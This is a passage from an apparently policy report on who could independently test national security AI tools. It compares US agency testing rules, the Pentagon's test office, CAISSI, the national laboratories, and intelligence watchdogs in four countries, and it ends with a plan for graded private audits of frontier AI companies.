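| Biometrics | Inferring religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometrics alone | Identifying people in real time from biometrics alone, for military or police action |
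| Immigration | Letting AI make the final decision on status or entry | Letting AI significantly influence that decision |
| Intelligence reports | Circulating analysis based solely on AI without warning the reader | Using AI as the sole means of producing a finished report |
| Use of force | Estimating collateral damage before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight | None listed; a separate Pentagon directive covers autonomous weapons |
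| Weapons of mass destruction | Removing the human from actions critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons | Designing, testing or managing nuclear, chemical or biological materials that could become weapons |

Two of these bans were conditional. A commander could use AI to estimate civilian casualties if trained staff oversaw the system and it had been rigorously tested, and an analyst could circulate a report written entirely by AI if it carried a suitable warning.

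Outside the listed activities, a use was high-impact if the AI's output served as "a principal basis" for a decision that could create significant risks, such as to national security, privacy or safety. That wording fits a tool that proposes targets better than one that filters footage. An agency could argue that an inspector's conclusion is based on what the inspector saw, and that the software only chose the clips. When the filter misses relevant footage, no decision follows, so the definition was weakest for the errors that are hardest to discover.

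From April 2025, the framework required agencies to assess a high-impact tool's purpose, benefits, risks and data before using it, and to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. They had to test the tool in a realistic context, and not use it if it failed to perform as intended. They also had to train its operators, guard against automation bias and keep monitoring the tool in use. These requirements cover much of what a competent review involves, but the framework set no maximum error rate or minimum number of test cases. It required only that agencies test "sufficiently", so an agency could have decided that 11 events were enough.

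The provision on who evaluates a system was looser still. An "independent reviewing authority" not directly involved in developing the system had to evaluate it, but only "to the extent practicable". The authority could be the agency's own chief AI officer or another of its officials with testing duties.

The chief AI officer's other duties made this worse. The officer had to promote AI and normally chaired the governance board that received the evaluation. The officer could also waive any of the minimum practices for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if meeting the requirement would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". One person could therefore promote a tool, evaluate it, receive the evaluation and exempt the tool from some of the rules.

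The officer had to report each waiver to the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days, and departments had to publish the total number of waivers every year. Outsiders could have seen from the totals whether waivers were becoming more common, but not which tools they covered.

### What remains of the 2024 rules

Very little of this is still in force, because the White House withdrew the framework with its June 2026 memorandum. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the administration called the 2024 memorandum behind the framework outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

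The new memorandum still calls for rigorous testing, and it forbids using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. However, it doesn't list high-impact uses or require an evaluator from outside the development team. EPIC objects that nothing comparable has replaced the framework. By contrast, Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as more cautious than the administration's initial approach, which gave technology firms a relatively free hand. Both readings are defensible, because the president has ordered agencies to test their tools but hasn't specified who should do it.

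Two follow-up documents could settle more than the memorandum does. One is the overdue governance policy for AI in national security systems, which the Committee on National Security Systems has to write with OMB. The committee is better known for its work on cybersecurity, the subject of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). If the policy copies the civilian rules' question about independent review, it will bring back something like the 2024 requirement, possibly in a stronger form.

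The other document is a set of standard methods for testing national security AI. The Pentagon (acting through the National Security Agency) and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit it by early October. If the methods specify how many cases a test needs, or require staged events when real ones are rare, they would improve on the word "sufficiently" in the 2024 framework. But the methods first go to two White House officials for review and will be published only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never learn what counts as a pass.

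### A test office in the same department

The Pentagon has long had testers who don't work for the people buying or using the equipment. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The office guides and oversees operational testing, which shows whether a weapon works in realistic conditions, and live-fire testing, which shows how well it destroys targets and survives attack.

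The defence department's testing office has a much stronger legal position than a chief AI officer. Its director reports directly to the defence secretary and to Congress, and must give Congress an unclassified version of any restricted report, according to a letter from members of both armed services committees published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). But the director still works for the secretary, who also runs the programmes being tested.

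In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used that authority. His order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, with at most one senior executive. It also ended contractor support within seven days and put the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation in charge. Hegseth expected to save over $300 million a year by removing functions that were redundant or not required by law.

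Accounts of the office's earlier size differ. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted 126 authorised civilian positions in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), but its breakdown by unit adds up to 89. Only 106 of the 126 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Military Times reported in *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) that a defence official put the civilian staff at 82 at the time of the order. The order removed 63 to 76 percent of the civilians, depending on the starting figure. By January 2026 the number of positions had risen to 45.

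The office's workload fell too, but by less. Its oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some programmes had ended, merged or finished testing. The office had two or three programmes for each civilian position before the order, and nearly four in January 2026. These ratios understate the strain, because the office also lost contractors. Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, unfamiliar fields, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months, because a contractor managed it, and had fewer secure rooms for classified work, so for a time the office lost much of the access that is supposed to be insiders' main advantage.

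It is harder to say how much of this affects AI. The reorganisation abolished the directorate that dealt with emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO's breakdown lists staff for air, naval, land, space and cyber programmes, with no separate entry for AI. Those staff may still examine AI, since a drone in the air warfare group may contain plenty of it. But a reviewer who understands aircraft and has just taken on extra programmes is unlikely to have time to work out whether a vision model learned the wrong thing.

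The office also oversees only a small share of fast-track projects. In February 2026 it oversaw 15 of about 110 projects on the Pentagon's "middle tier" route, which lets the armed services skip some of the usual steps in buying equipment. The office's staff worry that the services could use this route to avoid required tests. AI tools seem especially likely to miss these tests, because software changes quickly and agencies want it quickly.

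Hegseth argues that slow buying also does harm. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in a speech in November 2025. The argument has some force, since troops who wait years for a good tool are worse off in the meantime. GAO also found that the changes streamlined some of the office's processes, and it identified a greater risk of hidden faults but no case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. But the argument works best for faults that people can notice in use and then fix. If a surveillance tool misses one vehicle in five, the people using it may not notice for years.

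The cuts also show how much the office's work depends on the wording of the law. Hegseth told the office to keep its "core statutory function" and drop the rest, and the law does not name middle-tier programmes. GAO asked whether Congress should require the office to oversee them. Congress could also require it to oversee AI tools that influence the use of force, however the Pentagon buys them. A president can withdraw a White House framework with one sentence in a memorandum, but the test office still exists after the cuts, and Congress has grounds to demand explanations.

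It is unclear whether the demands work. In the 2026 defence act, Congress ordered a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models and told the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. The legislators behind the August letter say the department is not meeting the funding requirement. The department also missed a deadline for telling Congress how the cuts had affected testing, and had still not reported by May 2026. By the end of July, all the office's unclassified annual reports, which people had used to judge whether weapons worked, had disappeared from its website.

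### A technical body in another department

A tester in another department doesn't answer to the head of the agency under review and has no stake in its programmes. The obvious American candidate is the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its job is to assess the safety of companies' new AI products.

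That is useful to a security agency, but it answers only part of the question. If an agency builds an intelligence tool on a commercial language model, CAISSI's tests might show that the model leaks information or is easy to manipulate, but not how often the finished tool overlooks an important lead in the agency's own files. To measure that, CAISSI's staff would need the files and an analyst who knows which leads matter. The June memorandum doesn't give them this role. The president addressed it to many officials, including the secretaries of defence, energy and homeland security, but not to the commerce secretary.

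CAISSI is also very small. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, November 2026). In fiscal 2024 the Pentagon's test office received slightly more than $10 million just to expand its oversight of middle-tier programmes. CAISSI can't afford many specialists at the salaries AI companies pay.

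CAISSI's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions, told Burke that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. A month earlier, The Information had reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The request and the planned move may be parts of the same change, but neither story establishes that.

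Critics of the arrangement fear the White House could alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others expect that being closer to the president would give CAISSI more influence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer Burke's specific questions, but in a general statement it pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks he had commissioned from his science and technology advisers.

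Other events at CAISSI add to the concern raised by the anonymous accounts. In April it had a director who lost the job within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now acting director. CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. None of this proves that anyone has changed a finding. But if CAISSI gave a favourable review to a tool the White House wanted to use, outsiders would have little way of knowing whether the review was honest.

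Moving the testers to another department protects them from the agency's managers but not from the president, to whom both departments answer. That exposure matters more for a tool the president has praised in public than for an obscure video filter. Most tools are obscure, and for those a tester in another department may be independent enough, provided the agency hands over the data and someone publishes at least a summary.

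### The national laboratories

The Energy Department's national laboratories are better equipped than CAISI for work on nuclear tools. They employ nuclear scientists and AI researchers, many with clearances, and have the facilities to handle classified data. They have also worked on testing, as in the study by Anderson and colleagues, and Oak Ridge's researchers caught the "curtains" mistake.

The national laboratories also build such tools, which weakens them as reviewers. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is developing software for surveillance review, and Sandia made the Limbo images that developers can use to train models. In the June memorandum the president also told the energy secretary to develop ways of applying AI to national security missions, which gives the department a stake in their success. Contractors run nearly all the laboratories, and a laboratory that hopes for more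 work from an agency may hesitate to embarrass it.

To reduce the problem, a laboratory that had no part in building a tool could test it on cases the developers have never seen. A body other than the agency using the tool could choose the laboratory and pay for the work, so that the laboratory would not risk losing a customer by reporting a bad result. The AI test range for national security uses planned in the June memorandum could give laboratories a place to run such tests, if Congress funds it. For a satellite search tool, one laboratory might assemble the images and hide a few known facilities among them, while another runs the tool and counts how many it misses. The agency's analysts would still have to judge whether the hidden facilities resembled anything a real adversary would build.

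## Can standing watchdogs review them?

Laboratories and test offices can measure how often a tool errs, but they usually need an agency to invite them in and hand over the data. Watchdogs avoid one of the biggest obstacles to independent review because they have a legal right to see an agency's secrets and can usually choose what to review. But most watchdogs exist to decide whether an agency obeyed the law, and a tool can be legal even if it misses much of what it is meant to detect.

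The table compares the main bodies in four countries.

| | United Kingdom | Canada | Netherlands | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies | Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), with its Technology Advisory Panel (TAP) | National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) | Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services (CTIVD) | Inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board |
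| Legal access | TAP can demand documents and information | Everything except cabinet confidences | Direct access to the services' computer systems; testimony under oath | Broad, but with exceptions for some intelligence work |
| Technical staff | Five outside experts, part-time | A technology team | Own staff, plus outside experts when needed | GAO has a science and technology team; the others vary |
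| Power to stop a practice | Judges can refuse warrants; TAP only advises | None; it recommends | Can have some datasets destroyed | None; all three recommend |
| Publication | Unclassified version of TAP's report | Edited versions of reviews | Public unless state secrets prevent it | Mostly public, with some classified reports |
| Work on AI | Assessment framework, April 2025 | Review opened October 2025 | Part of a June 2026 report; a separate inquiry announced | Audit framework, 2021, and several audits |

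### Britain: technical advisers for the judges

British intelligence agencies and police need a judge's approval for their most intrusive surveillance. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner and nine judicial commissioners, all serving or retired judges, can stop an operation by refusing the warrant. But a judge who approves the collection of messages may know little about the software that will sort them.

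The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 therefore gave the judges a panel of technical advisers. According to IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel*, the panel advises them on changing technology and on ways to use surveillance powers while intruding less on privacy. Ministers can also ask for its advice. The panel makes no decisions, and the judges are free to ignore its advice.

IPCO lists five panel members. The chair, Muffy Calder, is a computer scientist at Glasgow who studies complex, sensor-driven systems. Alison Etheridge is professor of probability at Oxford, and Richard Mortier of Cambridge works on machine learning and on processing personal data privately. John Davies and Duncan Attwell have spent most of their careers with government agencies and their suppliers. Together, the members cover statistics, machine learning and security engineering well. Mortier's professorship is in human-data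 interaction, the closest the panel comes to human factors. IPCO's own lawyers and inspectors have to provide the expertise in law and audit practice.

Calder, interviewed as chair for Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers*, said the members work part-time. They split their hours about equally between advising the judges, joining inspections, and looking out for technology the agencies might use next. On an inspection, a panel member can help the inspector phrase a question or understand the answer. In 2019 one member advised a judge who then approved two orders for a trial of internet connection records, which show the websites and services people use.

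TAP's influence depends on somebody asking for its view. Computer Weekly understands that the Commissioner did not consult the panel before approving a secret order against Apple in January 2025, after which the company withdrew an encryption service from Britain. IPCO will neither confirm nor deny that the order exists. Calder would not discuss the case, but said she was comfortable with how IPCO consults the panel.

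Panel members have attended workshops on AI at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and developed a three-level AI training programme for judges and IPCO staff. They have also advised on software that recognises speakers by their voices. Their main public product is the AI Proportionality Assessment Aid of April 2025, written with experts from the Alan Turing Institute. An intrusion is proportionate if the expected benefit justifies it. According to IPCO's summary (2025), the aid has questions for four stages in a model's life and shows how they might work using a hypothetical tool that searches intercepted calls for a suspect's voice.

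1. At the concept stage, the agency asks whether it needs AI at all, what biases and constraints to expect, and when it will retrain and retest the model. Searching by telephone number might find the suspect with far less intrusion.
2. During development, the questions turn to the data: how sensitive it is, how much the model needs, whether people must inspect it, and whether it is biased or corrupted. Training a voice model may mean that staff listen to calls by people whom nobody suspects of anything.
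3. In operation, the agency considers whether this use suits the model, where the incoming data came from, how the tool delivers results and what a person must check. A model that learned from clear recordings may do badly on a noisy line.
4. When the agency exploits the results, it has to decide who may see them, what training those people need, and how to report harm. It also looks for chains of models. If a voice match automatically starts a second tool that maps the speaker's contacts, one wrong match can bring in dozens of innocent people.

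These are sensible questions, and they reach the people who commission and build a tool while it is still easy to change. But the aid isn't IPCO policy, so agencies can ignore it without breaking a rule, and IPCO's summary includes no error rate or pass mark. The numbers are missing because Calder, who hoped to measure intrusion mathematically when TAP started, has since concluded that too much depends on context. Miss rates and false alarm rates are much easier to measure than intrusion, though, and a later version of the aid could ask agencies to supply them.

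### MI5 and the argument about trust

TAP's best-known inspection concerned data handling. In November 2018 IPCO, with help from panel members, identified "serious deficiencies" in the computer systems where MI5, the domestic security service, kept data obtained under warrants. Inspectors, again with TAP's help, spent 48 days at MI5 over four inspections between March and September 2019. According to Computer Weekly, a tribunal found in 2023 that MI5 had held people's data unlawfully and that home secretaries had kept signing warrants despite clear signs of the problem.

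So a watchdog with technical help can examine a large secret system in detail. But this examination took a long time to start. MI5 knew of problems as early as 2015 or 2016, and internal documents compared parts of the system to the "Wild West", but it told neither the home secretary nor its overseers. The right to look at anything is of limited use to inspectors who don't know where to look. The same would apply to a tool whose known weakness was recorded only in an engineer's email.

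The second MI5 case is more troubling. In June 2025 the BBC reported that false information from MI5 had persuaded IPCO to change a critical report on the service's handling of an agent, a violent neo-Nazi who had attacked his girlfriend. IPCO told the BBC that MI5 had "misled" it and that the assurances were "incorrect". The case did not involve AI, but an agency could soften a review of software in the same way, for example by falsely assuring reviewers that analysts check every match by hand. That claim would be harder to disprove than one about a single agent.

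Critics think the British system relies too much on the agencies' good faith. Section 247 of the Act lets TAP make organisations disclose documents and information, but as of 2025 TAP had never used this power. Three of the panel's six members in 2025 came from industry or government, and at least two of those three had made careers at GCHQ. The Commissioner chooses members on the chair's advice and does not advertise the posts. Members also need the highest level of vetting. The Home Office once refused clearance to Eric Kind, whom IPCO wanted as head of investigations, after MI5 objected to his work with privacy groups. Caroline Wilson Palow of Privacy International, which helped bring the case over MI5's data, told Computer Weekly that "we must verify, not trust alone". Ian Brown, a consultant on internet regulation, wants TAP to publish more of its advice and to appear before Parliament's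 intelligence committee, in private where necessary.

Calder replies that the members are experts and do not represent their former employers. She thinks the panel works well because the agencies trust it, and that more formality would make its work bureaucratic without improving it. She said that nobody had ignored the panel's advice in her time, and that she would not do the job if it were a token. Her point about expertise is fair, since somebody who has built surveillance systems knows where their faults are likely to be. Trust also has a practical benefit, because an agency that expects a hostile reception won't describe its plans early, and early advice is much of what TAP offers.

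The panel needs the agencies' trust to learn what they are planning, but it also needs evidence to find out whether a finished tool works. It could routinely ask for the test cases and logs, which need not insult anybody. Nobody has used section 247. This may be because the agencies always hand over what the panel wants, or because the panel hasn't wanted anything they would refuse. After the false assurances to IPCO, the first explanation is not enough on its own.

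### Canada: a broad review with broad access

On 27 October 2025 Marie Deschamps, who chairs NSIRA, wrote to Canada's prime minister and other ministers to open a review of AI in national security and intelligence. Her letter, NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025), also went to about twenty senior officials, including the heads of the signals intelligence agency and the food inspection agency. That range is a strength of the Canadian arrangement. NSIRA can review national security work in any federal department, so it can examine a tool used for that work even if a border or tax agency runs it.

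The agency may see all information the departments hold, including classified and legally privileged material, except cabinet confidences. It can ask for documents, briefings, interviews and access to systems, and the letter raises the possibility of "independent inspections of some technical systems". The cabinet exception matters less for a technical review than it may seem. Cabinet confidences might explain why ministers approved a tool, but its error rates should be in the department's own test records, if the department measured them.

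NSIRA is asking how departments define, use and govern AI. It wants a baseline for later reviews and a list of gaps that need attention. This is a sensible start, because nobody can pick the riskiest tools to examine without knowing which tools exist. The letter announced the work and reported no findings. A survey of some twenty organisations could also end up describing policies and committees without showing how well any tool works. The technical inspections would be the most valuable part, but the letter says only that the review "may" include them.

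If NSIRA's reviewers find a problem, they can recommend that a department stop, but they cannot order it to. A separate official, the Intelligence Commissioner, must approve certain ministerial authorisations for intelligence work before they take effect. As in Britain, the power to block therefore covers some types of surveillance, but not the software itself.

### The Netherlands: inside the services' systems

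CTIVD checks whether the Netherlands' civilian and military intelligence services act lawfully. Its *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) describes its powers, which are the most direct of the four. CTIVD's staff can work in the services' own computer systems and question employees, who must answer, under oath if necessary. The committee can also bring in outside experts. Like IPCO, it lets an agency comment on draft findings before publication. MI5's false assurances did damage at that stage in Britain, but such assurances are less likely to succeed with investigators who have read the underlying records themselves.

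The committee's latest major report, number 84, deals with bulk datasets. These are large collections of personal data, sometimes millions of records, mostly about people the services have no interest in. The services buy some, receive others from informants or foreign partners, and obtain more by hacking. According to CTIVD's *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026), investigators searched the services' systems for policies, requests and permissions, and questioned staff in person and in writing. They then drew a sample of datasets, weighted towards the riskier ones, and followed each from preparation and access to use and destruction. The report has no secret version or annex.

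The investigation found many problems. Employees had access to restricted data without authorisation, some periodic reviews were late or had not happened, and nobody had central control of the scattered systems. The military service had kept some data with no valid end date. It destroyed this data during the investigation, and the committee could not establish which datasets were involved.

CTIVD warned that AI could make bulk data both more useful and more intrusive, though its report was not mainly about AI. The investigators reported no sign that the services had used improper algorithms in the cases they studied. This is mildly reassuring at best, because the sample was small and staff in those cases were looking up particular details, such as who used a certain telephone number, a task that needs little algorithmic analysis. The finding also relied partly on usage logs, which the committee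 judged elsewhere in the report to be inadequate for detecting unauthorised use.

More importantly, CTIVD found that some departments had exempted data used to "support" the services' work from the rules on access, retention and deletion. The report's examples of support include improving models or applications. CTIVD ruled the exemption unlawful because the law makes no such distinction, although it accepted that limiting access to a few employees gave the data reasonable protection in practice. *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes in* (2026), by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, concludes that the services "appear to be training their own AI" on citizens' data. That may be right, but CTIVD didn't go that far, and improving a model can mean testing it or correcting its settings rather than training it.

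The services' ministers, Heerma and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2026), replied on 1 July in *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets*. They accepted most of the thirteen recommendations in whole or part and conceded that the exemption had no legal basis. They described the data as mostly technical, with very little about identifiable people. They did not promise to end the practice, but said the services would discuss with CTIVD what to do until a new law could deal with it. According to NL Times' *Dutch intelligence agencies accused of privacy breaches in large-scale data processing* (2026), the defence ministry called the use of bulk data "essential" to the services' work.

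The ministers rejected one recommendation outright, for a framework to decide when the services should assess several datasets together. They feared that it would put even harmless datasets under strict rules. But AI tools are good at combining sources, and two datasets that each reveal little may reveal a great deal when a model links them. The ministers accepted, with reservations, a recommendation to explore automatic tracing of data through the services' systems. Tracing would let a reviewer who found a faulty match see which intelligence reports had used it.

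CTIVD has some binding powers, but they cover only part of what it oversees. Its complaints department can issue binding decisions, and one of these, on a complaint by Bits of Freedom, forced the services to destroy data on millions of citizens that they had kept too long. Its oversight department can make binding decisions on, among other things, how long the services keep certain datasets. If the services obtained a dataset by special means such as hacking, they must destroy it after eighteen months unless the minister extends the period. The department can declare an extension unlawful and have the data destroyed, subject to appeal. It has no such power over datasets that the services bought or received from informants, and CTIVD found that these more often contained the most sensitive information.

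The committee also judges lawfulness and leaves effectiveness to ministers, parliament and the national audit office. It could still examine error rates, because Dutch law requires the services to process data carefully, and CTIVD takes that to include ensuring that data are correct and up to date. A tool that often attached the wrong name to a telephone number could therefore be unlawful as well as ineffective. The committee has some relevant experience, including a 2022 report, also available in English, on software that gathers information from open sources. In its latest annual report, it announced an inquiry into the services' use of AI and automated data analysis, which could test this approach directly.

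### The dispute over the new Dutch law

The committee may have to conduct that inquiry while its own powers are changing. In late August 2026 the government published a draft law to replace the current intelligence act. The government argues that threats from states such as Russia and China are developing faster than existing oversight procedures can handle, according to The Hague Insider's *New law gives Dutch intelligence agencies AIVD and MIVD more power* (2026).

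CTIVD and the TIB, which reviews requests to use special powers before they are used, jointly objected to the draft bill. CTIVD (2026) describes the draft as out of balance because it widens the services' powers while leaving safeguards unchanged or weakening them. The watchdogs question whether the provisions on automation, including AI, are necessary and proportionate. They also object that some outside checks would become weaker or come later. The government plans to merge the two watchdogs, and they see too few guarantees that the merged body would have the independence, powers and resources to do its job. They welcome the plan to write internal compliance and audit into law.

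One provision would let the services run AI over a bulk dataset before anyone had decided whether their staff may look at it, according to DutchNews' *Intelligence watchdogs warn new spy powers threaten rule of law* (2026). The software would sort everybody in the dataset before that decision, and the people it picked out would be more likely to attract an investigator's attention. Supporters could argue that this protects privacy, since software can discard millions of irrelevant records without anyone reading them. But a watchdog that examined only the later decision on staff access would see only what the tool had left, so the watchdog would have to check the tool itself, including any people the tool wrongly flagged or discarded.

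Two privacy groups also oppose the bill. Nieuws.nl's *Nieuwe inlichtingenwet onder vuur om massa-surveillance* (2026) reported in October that Privacy First expects mass surveillance and Bits of Freedom fears breaches of citizens' fundamental rights. Bert Hubert, a former intelligence officer who later served as a supervisor, told DutchNews that he had never seen the watchdogs so critical.

### The United States: three kinds of watchdog

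American oversight is spread over more bodies. Most large departments have an inspector general, who audits and investigates the department and reports to both its head and Congress. Inspectors general can see most of an agency's records and already employ auditors with security clearances. In 2020 the Pentagon's inspector general examined how the department governed and protected its AI data and technology, and found that some components and contractors had not consistently applied basic security controls, such as strong passwords. Such audits help in reviewing tampering and evidence handling, but this one didn't establish how often any tool was wrong.

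The executive branch can also block an inspector general's audit or dismiss the inspector general. The defence secretary can block an audit that touches on intelligence or operational plans if national security requires it, and must then explain the decision to Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the thirty days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful that September but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

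GAO works for Congress, so the president's departments have no control over its staff. Its AI accountability framework, published in June 2021, is the closest thing in the four countries to a manual for auditing an AI system. It has four parts. Governance covers goals, responsibilities and the people involved. Data covers the origin and reliability of the model's training data and of the data it now processes. Performance covers whether the system and its components meet defined measures, and monitoring covers whether they continue to do so and whether the agency still needs them. For each practice, the framework gives auditors questions to ask and procedures for checking the answers.

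GAO showed how this works in a February 2024 report on the Department of Homeland Security. The department's public inventory listed two AI uses in cybersecurity, but officials admitted that one of them wasn't AI. The auditors checked the other, which detects personal information in reports of cyber threats, against eleven practices from the framework and found that the department had fully carried out four. It had not documented where its data came from or assessed whether the data were reliable, so its other evidence about the tool's performance was hard to trust. GAO found this serious gap by auditing records and did not need to run the model.

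The same method should work on a classified tool if GAO can get access to it. GAO regularly examines classified Pentagon programmes, but access is harder to get at intelligence agencies. It can sue most agencies that withhold records, but not over activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. For those, it depends on cooperation or on pressure from Congress.

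The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is the American body most like a specialist watchdog for secret technology. It has five members, confirmed by the Senate, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The board can see classified records from across the executive branch, but it can review only efforts against terrorism, and agencies can reject its advice. In 2024 Patel and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union proposed it as a model for overseeing AI in national security.

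The best argument for the model is the board's 2014 report on the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. The board concluded, as another watchdog might have, that the programme lacked a proper legal basis. It also examined the cases that officials offered as successes, and found none involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It published enough for outsiders to follow its reasoning, and Congress ended the bulk collection the following year. A review of an AI tool also needs to examine whether the tool is lawful and whether it works, and to publish its reasoning in similar detail, but it needs someone who can design a test as well.

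The board is a useful model, but its recent history also shows that removing members can keep a watchdog from doing much of its work. In January 2025 the president removed the board's three Democratic members, including the computer scientist Edward Felten. That left one member, two short of a quorum. A district judge ruled in May that the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. The staff could still finish some work, including a 2025 report on face recognition at airport checkpoints, but without a quorum the board cannot adopt reports or open new investigations in its own name. How useful the board is in late 2026 depends on whether the president and the Senate have filled the seats.

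A new board for national security AI could have a wider remit, a permanent technical staff and the right to run its own tests. Congress could also let members stay until their successors arrive, and let the staff continue investigations when seats are empty. Protecting members from dismissal would be harder, since the courts have recently given presidents more freedom to remove such officials. GAO is less exposed to presidential pressure because it belongs to Congress, so it is the safer choice for these reviews in the United States if Congress also gives it a firm right to intelligence records.

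## Can private auditors or scientific panels review them?

Watchdogs have the right to see an agency's secrets, but few of them can design a test of a machine-learning tool. Private AI auditors test models professionally, but security agencies generally have no duty to give them access. Governments have long turned to panels of academic scientists, many with security clearances, when a technical question was too hard or too awkward for their own staff.

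### Four levels of confidence

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest plan for private audits. It covers companies that build "frontier" systems, meaning general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best available. An outside auditor would use a company's confidential information to check its safety and security claims, and would judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits, and several of his nearly fifty co-authors work for organisations that test AI models or certify products. They know the work well, but some of them would benefit if governments made such audits compulsory.

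The plan grades audits by how much confidence they justify.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could conclude | What could still go unnoticed | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests through the model's interface, some internal documents | Standard tests found no dangerous ability or glaring fault | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment | Feasible, with early pilots done |
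| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, test logs, staff interviews | The company's own tests can be reproduced, and it followed its release rules in the cases examined | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Years; full access to models, and authority to examine anything | The company is not hiding a major training run, and its main safety claims hold | Tampered monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
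| 4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, hardware checks, surprise inspections | The claims hold even if the company tries hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust the company. At the first level, the auditor reads what the company provides and largely believes it. At the second, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, asks staff how they make decisions in practice, and checks that the tested model is the one customers get. This can expose negligence and cherry-picked results, but the auditor still assumes that the sample is representative and that nobody is lying.

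That would be a risky assumption to make about a security agency. MI5 gave false assurances to a watchdog with strong legal powers, and an auditor with only a contract would be easier to mislead. The third level would catch most concealment, and the fourth is meant to withstand a determined cheat. Brundage and colleagues took the fourth level's standard from arms control, where each side expects the other to look for loopholes. They think meeting that standard would probably require government involvement and perhaps auditors with security clearances. In January they considered the third level very difficult and the fourth infeasible.

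Cost is another limit. One very loose estimate is $300,000 to $600,000 for a first-level audit, $1 million or more for the second level, and several million dollars a year for the higher two. CAISSI's whole annual budget would pay for ten second-level audits at most.

### Who audits the auditors?

An auditor who depends on the client's fees has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties and would standardise contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. People who move between the industry and auditing would have to wait out a cooling-off period. At the second level, auditors would also need enough other income to afford losing the client. At the third, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

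The plan also includes a nonprofit to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the accountants of companies listed on American stock exchanges. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. That could work well for audits of companies, but if the nonprofit also supervised reviews of the government's own tools, the government would be approving the standards for its own examination.

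Some of the practical rules would suit a security agency with little change. Auditors would run their tests in a secure environment where the audited party can't watch, so that nobody can tune the system to the questions. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion. An agency that withheld its test logs would then get a bad report, whereas now it may get no report.

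### A good model can still make a bad tool

Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing entire companies because an audit of one part can be misleading about the whole. A company may have many versions of a model, and the auditor may see only the best-behaved one. Somebody may change a setting after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, and a company may guard its public service well but its research computers poorly. The same reasoning is a case against treating an audit of a company as a review of what an agency does with its product.

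Like CAISSI's tests of a commercial model, a company's audit can't show how often an agency's finished tool misses an important lead. Even the findings about the model may not apply to the agency's tool, because developers sometimes give government customers versions with different safeguards, and the agency then adds its own instructions.

Research on auditing has been slow to deal with this. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) starts with aviation, where regulators require audits of how an aircraft's parts work together. Those audits need an independent outside auditor and a traceable process, and system-wide faults have to be tested on the whole system. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, show what can happen when such oversight fails. Boeing had updated control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked training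 in countering the errors it caused.

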